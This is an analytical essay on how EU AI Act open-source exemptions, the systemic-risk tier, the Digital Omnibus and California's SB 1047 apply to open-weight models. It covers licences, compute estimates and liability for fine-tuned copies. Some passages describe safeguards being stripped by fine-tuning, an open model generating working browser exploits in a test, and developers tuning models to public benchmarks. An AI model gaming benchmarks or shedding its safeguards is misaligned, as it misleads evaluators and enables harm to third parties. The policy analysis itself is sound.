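- Use: the developer promises not to use its intellectual property to restrict the model's use or charge for it. It can still insist on credit, and on the same or comparable terms when someone passes the model on.
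- Modification: anyone can change the model, again without paying.
- Distribution: anyone can share the model and modified versions of it, on limited conditions such as naming the original authors.

The last of these is slightly confusing, because the Commission wants people to be free to release their modified versions under other terms, even closed ones, yet also accepts licences that require them to keep the same terms. Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, takes this to mean that both kinds of licence qualify, which seems the only sensible reading.

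The European Commission also gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- The user may use the model only for research or other non-commercial purposes.
- The user may not pass on the model or parts of it.
- The user needs an additional licence above a certain number of users.
- The user needs a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

A licence can still qualify if it prohibits uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and based on objective criteria that don't single out particular groups. A clause against developing biological weapons would presumably be allowed. Developers can't use this exception to stop licensees from competing with them, because that restriction protects a business.

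Many licences fall between these two. BigScience, for example, released BLOOM under a licence that forbids several uses, including giving medical advice. A developer could defend such a ban as a safety measure, but a hospital with its own experts might call it disproportionate. The guidelines leave such questions to a case-by-case assessment.

### Payment and personal data

Under Recital 103, a component released under a free licence still loses the exemption if its provider charges for it or monetises it in other ways, "including through the provision of technical support or other services". Read literally, this would exclude a large part of the industry, because companies with open-weight models commonly make money by selling hosting or support. Osborne warned developers of this in April 2025.

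Three months later the European Commission read the recital much more generously. It treats these arrangements as monetisation:

- Academics use the model for free, but commercial or large-scale users pay.
- The model does not work, or nobody can reach it, without paid support.
- The developer hosts the model only on its own website, and charges for entry or shows visitors paid advertisements.

A developer that gives away a model does not lose the exemption by selling support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, so long as people can use the free model without buying anything. Mistral can therefore go on publishing some models openly and selling others. Under Recital 103, transactions between microenterprises, which in EU law are firms with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover, do not affect the exemption either.

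The Commission's guidelines are stricter than the recital on personal data. The recital allows a developer to use personal data to improve security, compatibility or interoperability, but the guidelines mention only security and rule out any commercial gain. A developer could lose the exemption if its download form asks for a name and an employer and its sales department also sees the answers.

In 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and their partners asked lawmakers to confirm that uploading a model triggers no duties. Recital 103 provides only that sharing a component through an open repository is not in itself monetisation, so a company that uploads a model for free can still be placing it on the market.

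### Llama 3.1 and Apache 2.0

Meta's community licence for Llama 3.1 lets most people use, change and share the model for free, including in commercial products. But any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. The Commission's guidelines don't name any licence, but their example of a user threshold matches this clause almost exactly. The Commission's test requires that anyone can use the model freely, so it wouldn't help Meta to argue that the clause affects only a handful of giant rivals and spares start-ups that grow to that size later.

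The later licences for Llama 4 and the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 have a more obvious problem. They withhold the licence rights from people and companies based in the EU, which seems to conflict with a test that rejects unfair discrimination by country of origin.

The licence makes no difference for the largest Llama 3.1 model, because its training compute puts it in the systemic-risk tier anyway. It matters for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Meta trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb gives roughly 7 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so both count as general-purpose models but fall below the stricter tier. If the Commission applies its guidelines as written, Meta must have a technical file and documentation for downstream developers ready for both by August 2027, the deadline for older models. A firm that builds on Llama and doesn't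 get the documentation can complain to the AI Office. A firm that only fine-tunes the model lightly does not take over Meta's duties, because under the Commission's rough test it becomes a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence, easily qualifies. Anyone can use, change, sell and share the work. People who pass it on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed, but they can license their own version under different terms. The licence has no user limit and no list of forbidden uses. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B under it. But a developer who released a model under Apache 2.0 and kept the weights behind a paid website would get no exemption, because the weights would not be public and access would not be free.

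No authority approves licences in advance, so each developer has to judge whether its own qualifies. According to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, the AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects these to continue. The office may settle doubtful cases in private, and other developers would then learn little from them.

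### The dispute over the label

The Commission wrote these tests during a dispute over who may use the term "open source". On 10 April 2025, twelve days before it opened a public consultation on the guidelines, 31 MEPs sent the Commission a letter, which the Open Source Initiative later published. Thirty of them came from five political groups, from the Left to the centre-right, and one belonged to no group. The MEPs had two complaints about Meta and a few other very large companies.

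The first complaint was that Meta made successful businesses negotiate a special licence and banned the use of Llama to train other AI systems, so that its models were open only "until a business wants to compete with them". The point about training was partly out of date, because Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1 if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The second complaint was that these companies kept back code and information about their training data, which made it hard for a small firm to judge the risks of bias or of breaking copyright and data protection law.

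The MEPs got most of what they wanted on licence restrictions. The Commission ruled out user limits but allowed safety restrictions, although the MEPs had described open source as free of any restriction on use. They got nothing on code or data, because the Commission did not make the exemption depend on releasing either.

The Open Source Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It doesn't require the data itself. Researchers call it "open-washing" when companies claim the reputation of open source without this kind of disclosure. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, compared more than 45 systems on 14 aspects of openness,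 from training data to documentation. It found that many were open-weight at best, and warned against judging openness by a single feature such as the licence. The AI Act's criteria go slightly beyond the licence but leave out most of the aspects the paper measured.

Some people suspect that the exemption encourages companies to misuse the term "open source". In the blog post *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, the software developer Willison (2025) found it credible that Meta uses the term partly because of the AI Act. The industry analyst Steve O'Grady replied that Meta had been misusing it for much longer, and pointed to the company's custom licence for its React software in 2017. O'Grady's explanation is more convincing, because Meta can easily handle the paperwork that the exemption would save and has more to gain from the goodwill of developers.

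Companies that release open-weight models object that hardly any of their models would meet a strict definition. Meta rejected the Open Source Initiative's version in 2024, saying that no single definition suits today's models. The Initiative's own checks support the claim that few models would qualify. EleutherAI's Pythia, the Allen Institute's OLMo and a few others passed, but Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, even though Mixtral has an Apache 2.0 licence. If the Commission had adopted this definition, the exemption would have applied mostly to research projects.

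But a model that loses the exemption remains legal. Its developer has to write two sets of documents and, if it is based abroad, appoint a representative. A company that can afford to train a competitive model can also afford this. The reply is stronger for a small team outside Europe, which might block European downloads rather than pay for a representative. A narrower remedy would be to exempt small developers from appointing a representative but still require the documents.

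### The Digital Omnibus

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It changed provisions around Articles 2(12), 53 and 54 but not those articles themselves, so the exemptions for open-source systems and models are the same as in 2024. Two other amendments affect open-source developers.

From 2 December 2026, a new ban in Article 5 applies to AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban includes open-source systems, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover anything that falls under Article 5. It applies to systems built for this purpose and to systems that lack reasonable safeguards and predictably produce such images "without requiring significant technical modification". That wording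 gives some protection to developers whose safeguards other people have removed by heavy retraining. When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take reasonable corrective measures, and the recitals mention open-source release as something to take into account, which in practice gives open developers a lighter duty but not an exemption.

The other amendment changes Article 25(4), which covers agreements between the makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Lawmakers added suppliers of an "AI model" to those who must sign, and made breaches punishable by fines. The paragraph's open-source exception still does not cover general-purpose models. The developer of an open-source general-purpose model used in a high-risk system, such as one for recruitment, therefore seems to need a written agreement with the system's maker on information and technical help. Article 53(2) nevertheless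 exempts the same developer from documenting the model for downstream firms in general. Lawmakers did not explain how a developer could sign an agreement with someone who downloaded the model anonymously. The duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest.

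## Why the exemption stops at systemic-risk models

An open-source model loses its exemption when it enters the AI Act's systemic-risk tier. Its provider must then supply the same documentation as a closed competitor and comply with Article 55, which covers testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security. Article 55 applies in the same way whether the model runs on the provider's own servers or anyone can download it. Publishing the weights makes some of these duties easier to meet but leaves the provider with little it can do to meet others.

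### How a model enters the tier

A general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish in advance, the EU presumes that a model qualifies if its training compute exceeds a threshold. That threshold was still 10^25 FLOP after the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

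Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider must count the compute used for the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data, even data it later discards. The total excludes safety tests and failed experiments. It also excludes the training of a large "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A small model can therefore gain some of a large model's ability without the large model's training compute counting towards its total. The guidelines allow the provider's estimate to be off by up to 30 per cent.

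According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate, before the main training run starts, whether they will cross it. The developer of a large open-weight model may have to report the model months before the public can download it.

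In its notification, the provider can argue that the model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk tier, for example by citing benchmark results that show it is behind the leading models. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. But the Commission compares the model with the best ones at the time of notification, which could help open-weight developers, whose models have generally been some months behind the best closed ones. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the tier, and a provider with a qualifying licence would regain the exemption.

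The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, starting with the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. The Commission also mentions test results, access to tools and the number of users. The number of users will be hard to apply to open-weight models, since nobody can count the people who run their own copies. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

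### The compute calculation

The factor of six in the rule of thumb for training compute comes from counting operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training software works out the correction. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, this gives:

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

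The model's training compute is under a fifth of the EU threshold, so the provider can claim the exemption if its licence qualifies. A model with 70 billion parameters would cross the threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | AI Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical small model | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | Below the tier | Not covered |
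| Hypothetical medium model | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic | Not covered |
| Hypothetical very large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic | Covered if the compute cost over $100 million |

The rule for estimating training compute needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Only the parameters in use add to the compute, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so the presumption covers Llama but not V3, even though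 DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed the other open models of its day. The Commission could still designate V3.

### Article 55 after release

The four duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, take up only a few lines. The detail is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission published the code in July 2025. The Commission's list of signatories includes Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not Meta, which refused to sign, or the Chinese companies behind the leading open-weight models. Providers that haven't signed have to show by other means that they comply, and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

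Open release changes testing least, because most testing takes place before release. Under the Code, testers should try as hard as a realistic attacker would and examine the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. That version matters especially for an open-weight model, since it is closest to what a hostile user would end up with. Providers must also give independent testers free access to the model's most capable version, and a public download satisfies that requirement at no extra cost. These testers are normally entitled to the version with the fewest safeguards too, so a provider that doesn't publish it will have to give them access separately.

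The duty to reduce risk is much harder to meet. Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including attempts to undo them by fine-tuning, and providers should take their release strategy into account. The Code lists eight examples of suitable measures. One is filtering inputs and outputs, which works only where the provider runs the model. Refusal training is released with the weights, but others may then undo it. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable. Another example is limiting who can use the model at first, which can include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

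This example comes close to a recommendation that open-weight developers delay releasing weights. A company could offer a new model through an API for some months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights only if it found nothing serious. The Code doesn't require this, but it forbids signatories to release a model whose risks they have not judged acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin in case people get round their safeguards. If the risks later prove unacceptable, the provider should restrict or withdraw the model, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. An open-weight provider's judgement at release therefore has to hold for as long as anyone uses the model, including against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

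Incident reporting still applies after release, but the provider has less information. A signatory must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and within ten for a death. The operator of a closed model can check its logs, whereas an open-weight developer may never hear that an attacker used its model. On their own, these deadlines would give providers a reason not to look for incidents, so the Code requires them to look. They must review police and media reports, social media and research papers, and tell users and downstream modifiers how to report problems. The Code also suggests other methods, such as checking software repositories and known malware. These sources can reveal that an attack happened, but they will seldom show which model the attacker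 used, let alone the prompts, which the final report should include.

Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure and does not mention release. The Code gives open-weight developers a concession by ending the duty to protect a model against theft when its weights become publicly available. Until then, the developer must protect them as carefully as a closed company would, with encryption, background checks on staff and a register of every copy. Its security should at least withstand about ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million. This makes sense even for weights that will soon be public, because a thief who got them early would have a model whose safety tests were unfinished.

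The same commitment helps closed developers. A signatory does not have to protect a model less capable than at least one downloadable model, since a thief could download the better one. A strong open-weight release therefore relaxes the security duty for weaker closed models.

The Act is less clear about modified copies. The guidelines' one-third test also applies here, so a downstream modifier becomes a provider of a systemic-risk model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than it takes to train a new systemic-risk model from scratch. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so someone who turns a released model into a hacking tool will almost never owe any of the duties in Article 55. The original developer isn't responsible for each altered copy either, but its risk assessment before release must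 account for foreseeable changes.

The European Commission can now impose fines, but it says its first choice is still technical discussions with providers. An open-weight developer, like a closed one, is therefore likely to negotiate with the AI Office over what counts as a robust safeguard.

### Arguments about the limit

The argument for the limit is that developers lose control of a model when they release its weights. They cannot take the weights back, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor private copies. This does little harm if the model is weak, but if it can help plan a serious attack, the developer cannot withdraw it after discovering an error in its tests. Ordinary open models are excused from paperwork because they are transparent, but transparency does not make a powerful model less dangerous.

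Opponents of the limit are right that outside scrutiny makes models safer. Thousands of researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer, and some will find faults that the company's staff missed. Their findings can improve later models and defences. But corrections don't reach the copies already in use, so scrutiny after release is a poor substitute for testing before it. An open developer can also meet the testing duty partly with outsiders' help, so the value of their scrutiny is no reason to drop that duty.

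One objection is that a tier with heavy duties harms competition by favouring companies that already have safety departments and lawyers. Timothy B. Lee's mid-2024 estimate of computing costs implies that 10^25 FLOP cost roughly $10 million, and the price has fallen since. A well-funded start-up or a publicly funded research consortium can afford that. The Code lets small and mid-sized companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing, but they must still do the risk assessment, which may need expensive specialists in biology or cybersecurity.

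Compute is a poor measure of danger, as even supporters of the systemic-risk tier acknowledge. The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In their statement with the final text, they warned that the compute threshold might soon catch hundreds of models, most of them far from the most advanced. They asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold, a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and tests based on models' abilities.

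The Commission can change the threshold without asking Parliament for a new law. If it raised the threshold, every open-source model between the old and new levels would regain the exemption, although the wording of the exemption would stay the same. Open-source developers could therefore ask for a higher threshold as another carve-out, which would also benefit closed developers. Recital 111, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, says that the threshold should change as technology does. It also allows the Commission to consider how a provider places a model on the market, which might justify a lower threshold for downloadable models than for closed ones.

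### Evidence on marginal risk

When EU negotiators settled the exemption in December 2023, there was little good research on how much danger open release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for such research: identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They checked earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps. Most had left some out, often the comparison with what a criminal could already do using a search engine or a closed model.

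Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research could not yet establish the marginal risk of open models. They examined the automated discovery of software flaws as an example and knew of no attackers who had done it with an open model. They were more worried about fake intimate images, which people were already making with open image generators. They also listed benefits of open release, including faster science, less market concentration and a wider say over what models may do. NTIA took a similar view in its advice that July, finding too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

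Both sides could use these findings, since a lack of evidence for a risk is weak evidence that the risk is small. The findings also concern models from early 2024, and the cybersecurity example is now out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's work, describes an October 2026 test of the open-weight model GLM 5.3. Starting from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, the model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim.

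The Firefox result covers only some of the six steps in Kapoor and colleagues' standard. It demonstrates an ability, but an attacker might have got the same help from a closed model, though at some risk of being noticed. Browser makers can also respond by shipping fixes faster.

Some open-weight developers may not have installed many safeguards in the first place. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the same Chinese company, Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Dual-use work has both peaceful and harmful applications, so refusing would not have been right in every case. But if a model never refuses in these areas, it matters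 little whether its safeguards can be removed.

### The gap between open and closed models

The risk added by an open release depends partly on how far the model trails the best closed models. Several groups estimated this gap in 2026, usually by measuring how long after a closed model's release an open model matched it.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
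| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability, combined index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 months |

AISI compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed ones. The Decoder reports that one of AISI's two methods used 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, from beginner to expert. On these tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. For general ability, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at 8 points on its index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind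 the best closed model on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

Such figures may understate how far open models lag. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions were public, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers tune their models to the public tests or train on the questions, on purpose or by accident. The lag is also harder to measure in practice than on a test, because a real attack has many stages and weakness at one can make the whole attack fail.

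Both sides can use the gap of four to seven months between the best closed models and comparable open ones to support their case. Backers of open release can say that a new open model adds little, because a slightly better closed model is already on sale. Supporters of the limit can say that the gap gives society time to prepare before a dangerous ability is available to everyone without controls. The second argument seems stronger for cybersecurity. A large company can find and repair many flaws in that time, but hospitals and small firms often take longer to install the repairs. The gap also gives regulators an early warning, since tests on the best closed model indicate roughly what open models will be able to do a few months later.

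How far an open-weight model lags behind the most advanced models also affects its classification. A developer that wants its model removed from the systemic-risk tier must show that the model is not among the most advanced. A developer whose model is a year behind has a good case, but one that advertises being only three months behind will find it difficult to make that case.

### Moonshot's filtered training data

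Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, the kind of safeguard that best survives release. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for its predecessor.

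The filtering therefore lowered the model's score by under ten points, after a gain of more than 57 between generations. Developers of open-weight models can evidently reduce a dangerous ability on purpose, at least a little, which supports the Code's requirement that they try. But the model trained on filtered data was still far better at hacking than the previous one, probably because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove. Filtering may work better in biology, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised and developers can leave it out without making the model worse at most other things.

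If Moonshot defended the release under Article 55, it could cite the filtering as a mitigation. It would still have to show that the risk from a model scoring 81 per cent is acceptable, and a comparison with the unfiltered version would not be enough to show that.

### A biology model outside the tier

Measuring compute can also miss danger in small, specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for academic research. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the versions with 7 and 98 billion parameters only through an API with safety filters.

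Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their judgements aren't based on experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers think current biological tools add little to the danger. An attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and considerable skill. The paper is therefore a reason to assess ESM3's risks properly, but it doesn't establish that they are high.

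Its legal argument is stronger. Only a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk tier, and the Commission's guidelines identify such models by whether they can generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, so under the guidelines the Commission would not consider it for designation. Yet the Act's designation criteria mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers had models like ESM3 in mind.

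The paper gives the wrong compute figure for the smallest version, which is the downloadable one. It reports 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the general-purpose threshold of 10^23, but 6 × 1.4 billion parameters × 771 billion tokens is only about 6.5 × 10^21. The reported figure almost certainly belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. At about a fifteenth of the threshold, the downloadable model would fail the compute test as well as the language test, which would make the gap in the law wider than the paper claims.

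Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3, ideally while revising its guidelines. They also consider amending the Act and using export controls. Under the existing guidelines, a model below the threshold can exceptionally count as general-purpose if it handles a wide enough range of tasks. To apply this exception to ESM3, the Commission would have to decide that designing many kinds of protein is a wide enough range, although it treats a model that only plays chess or only forecasts the weather as too narrow.

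Designation would come late for the version that is already public. Qureshi and colleagues note that the usual way to reduce this kind of risk is to restrict who can use the model. EvolutionaryScale can still restrict access to its two larger models, but not to copies of the small one that people have already downloaded.

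## Who answers for modified models under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a powerful open-weight model to take reasonable care, before release, to keep modified copies from causing harm such as mass deaths. If someone fine-tuned the model to ignore its safeguards and used it in an attack that killed many people, the original developer would not have been automatically liable, but California's Attorney General could have sued if the developer had not taken that care. The person who modified the model would have had duties under the bill only after spending more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, although ordinary criminal and civil law would still have applied to the attack.

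SB 1047's rules on who is responsible for modified models changed several times in 2024, and some of the best-known objections apply more to an early draft than to the final text.

### From no limit to a quarter

Senator Wiener's February draft of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) defined a derivative model to include "a modified or unmodified copy" of another model, as well as a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only models that were "entirely independently trained". The amount of modification made no difference, so a company could train an old open-weight model for longer than the original developer had and still have only a derivative.

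The duties fell on the original developer. Before releasing a covered model, it had to have reasonable safeguards to prevent people from causing critical harm with the model "or a derivative model". It also had to set reasonable requirements for those who built derivatives, and withhold the model if an unreasonable risk remained. According to *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047*, a sympathetic guide to an early version of the bill, people who built on a large Llama model would have had no duties, because Meta would have been responsible for the model's safety.

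A developer could avoid most of these duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. It had to account for later modifications, so a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. A closed developer that failed this test could still rely on controlling access to its model, which an open-weight developer could not.

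On 5 June, Wiener narrowed the definition of a derivative model. In the new version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a model was no longer a derivative if someone fine-tuned it with "greater than 25 percent" of the computing power used to train the original. A developer that released a model for others to fine-tune also had to give them enough information to calculate this limit.

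In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, welcomed the change. He thought the critics were right about the February definition because it could have made anyone who released weights fully liable for unrelated models that other people later trained on top of theirs.

Mowshowitz defended keeping the original developer responsible for models with smaller modifications, since it had done most of the work. Under the 25 per cent rule, it would have supplied at least four-fifths of the total compute. He also argued that ending its responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tuned the model would amount to having no rules for open models. A developer could add safeguards that were trivial to remove, then disclaim responsibility for whatever happened after someone removed them.

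### The fixed limit and the committee's doubts

The percentage limit lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a fixed limit instead in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The Assembly amended the bill on 20 June, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Under the amended bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP created a new covered model and became its developer. A copy with less fine-tuning was a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remained responsible for it.

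For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the 25 per cent limit and the fixed limit were both 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For larger models, the fixed limit was better for the original developer. If the original model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train, a modifier would have taken over responsibility after adding 3 per cent of that compute instead of 25 per cent.

Two other changes in the same amendments made the bill stricter. The committee removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so every developer of a covered model would have the same duties. It also made developers responsible for derivatives as well as the original models, which closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model onto other machines and treat the copy as an exempt derivative.

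The committee had doubts about the fixed limit. At least for a model close to the threshold, the original developer would have to guarantee the model's safety even after fine-tuning that used almost a third as much compute as the original training. The committee wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." It noted that OpenAI told customers a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. By comparison, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leak that the committee considered roughly right.

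The rule of thumb for training compute gives an idea of how far such fine-tuning falls below the limit. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning take:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^5) = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

That is 25 million times less than the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, and would cost little more than a dollar at Timothy B. Lee's estimate of computing costs. Removing a model's safeguards might take more examples and several attempts, but would still stay far below the limit. A compute limit can identify a company that has done substantial new development, but it does little to identify who made a model dangerous.

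The committee responded by letting a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, revise the limit from 2027 as evidence accumulated. Summaries of the bill that July by the law firms Orrick (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) gave the fine-tuning limit in FLOP alone, with no minimum cost. The agency could raise or lower the limit, but one low enough to catch dangerous fine-tuning might also have covered universities and small companies that fine-tuned a covered model for harmless purposes.

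### The $10 million condition

In August Wiener added a minimum cost for fine-tuning. Under the bill's final text, a fine-tuned model would have become a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million at the market price of cloud computing. State officials could not have changed this dollar figure or the $100 million threshold for new models.

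Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that smaller fine-tuning runs would therefore never create obligations. A person also had to reach the limit alone to incur them. Several people may already have modified an open model, and the latest may not know how much compute the others used. Calvin expected existing common law to deal with people who split up a large run to avoid the rule.

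The cost condition protected modifiers, but it could have worked against original developers. Lee's estimate put the cost of 3 × 10^25 FLOP at about $30 million in mid-2024, so a modifier would initially have met the $10 million cost condition before the compute condition. Once prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, a modifier could have used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP without spending $10 million, and would then have had no duties.

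The final text also contains what looks like a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its cost "exceeds ten million dollars". Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars was neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The original developer could have argued that its duties regarding derivatives did not extend to cheap modifications, which are the most common kind and the hardest to prevent.

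Lawmakers probably didn't intend this. Calvin presented the $10 million condition as protection for people who fine-tune models and didn't mention similar protection for the original developer. The argument might also have failed in court. Critical harm included harm that the original covered model "materially enabled", and the developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of later modifications. The bill counted removing safeguards as one of these modifications, regardless of how much it cost.

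Even when responsibility for a heavily modified model passed to someone else, the original developer still had to address in its protocol the possibility that others would use its model to "create another covered model" in a way that could enable critical harm. It had to write this protocol before training began, when it could not know who would eventually use the model.

### Duties over copies outside the developer's control

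Some duties in the final text, including cybersecurity, incident reporting and the ability to carry out a full shutdown, applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would not have had to report an incident involving a modified copy on someone else's computer.

The duties to test and safeguard a model had no such limit. The developer had to take reasonable care to find out whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and to prevent them from causing or materially enabling critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. Most importantly, it could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm.

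Open-source licences commonly disclaim liability for what users do with the software, but SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for breaking the bill's rules or shifted it to users in return for access. An open-weight developer could still have forbidden dangerous uses in its licence, but it could not have made downstream modifiers liable for its own failure to take care.

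### Reasonable care and penalties

Before August, a developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended bill required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. Calvin described this as the most common standard in existing tort law, the law on compensation for harm. It requires people to act as a reasonable person would in the same situation.

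The reasonable assurance standard concerned the result that a protocol could promise, while the care standard that replaced it concerned the developer's conduct. A company might test its model against every known method of hostile fine-tuning, find no serious danger and release the weights, and then somebody might invent a method that works a year later. Under the care standard, the company could point to the quality of its tests, even though they had missed the danger. The old standard was less strict than it sounds, because the June text specified that reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

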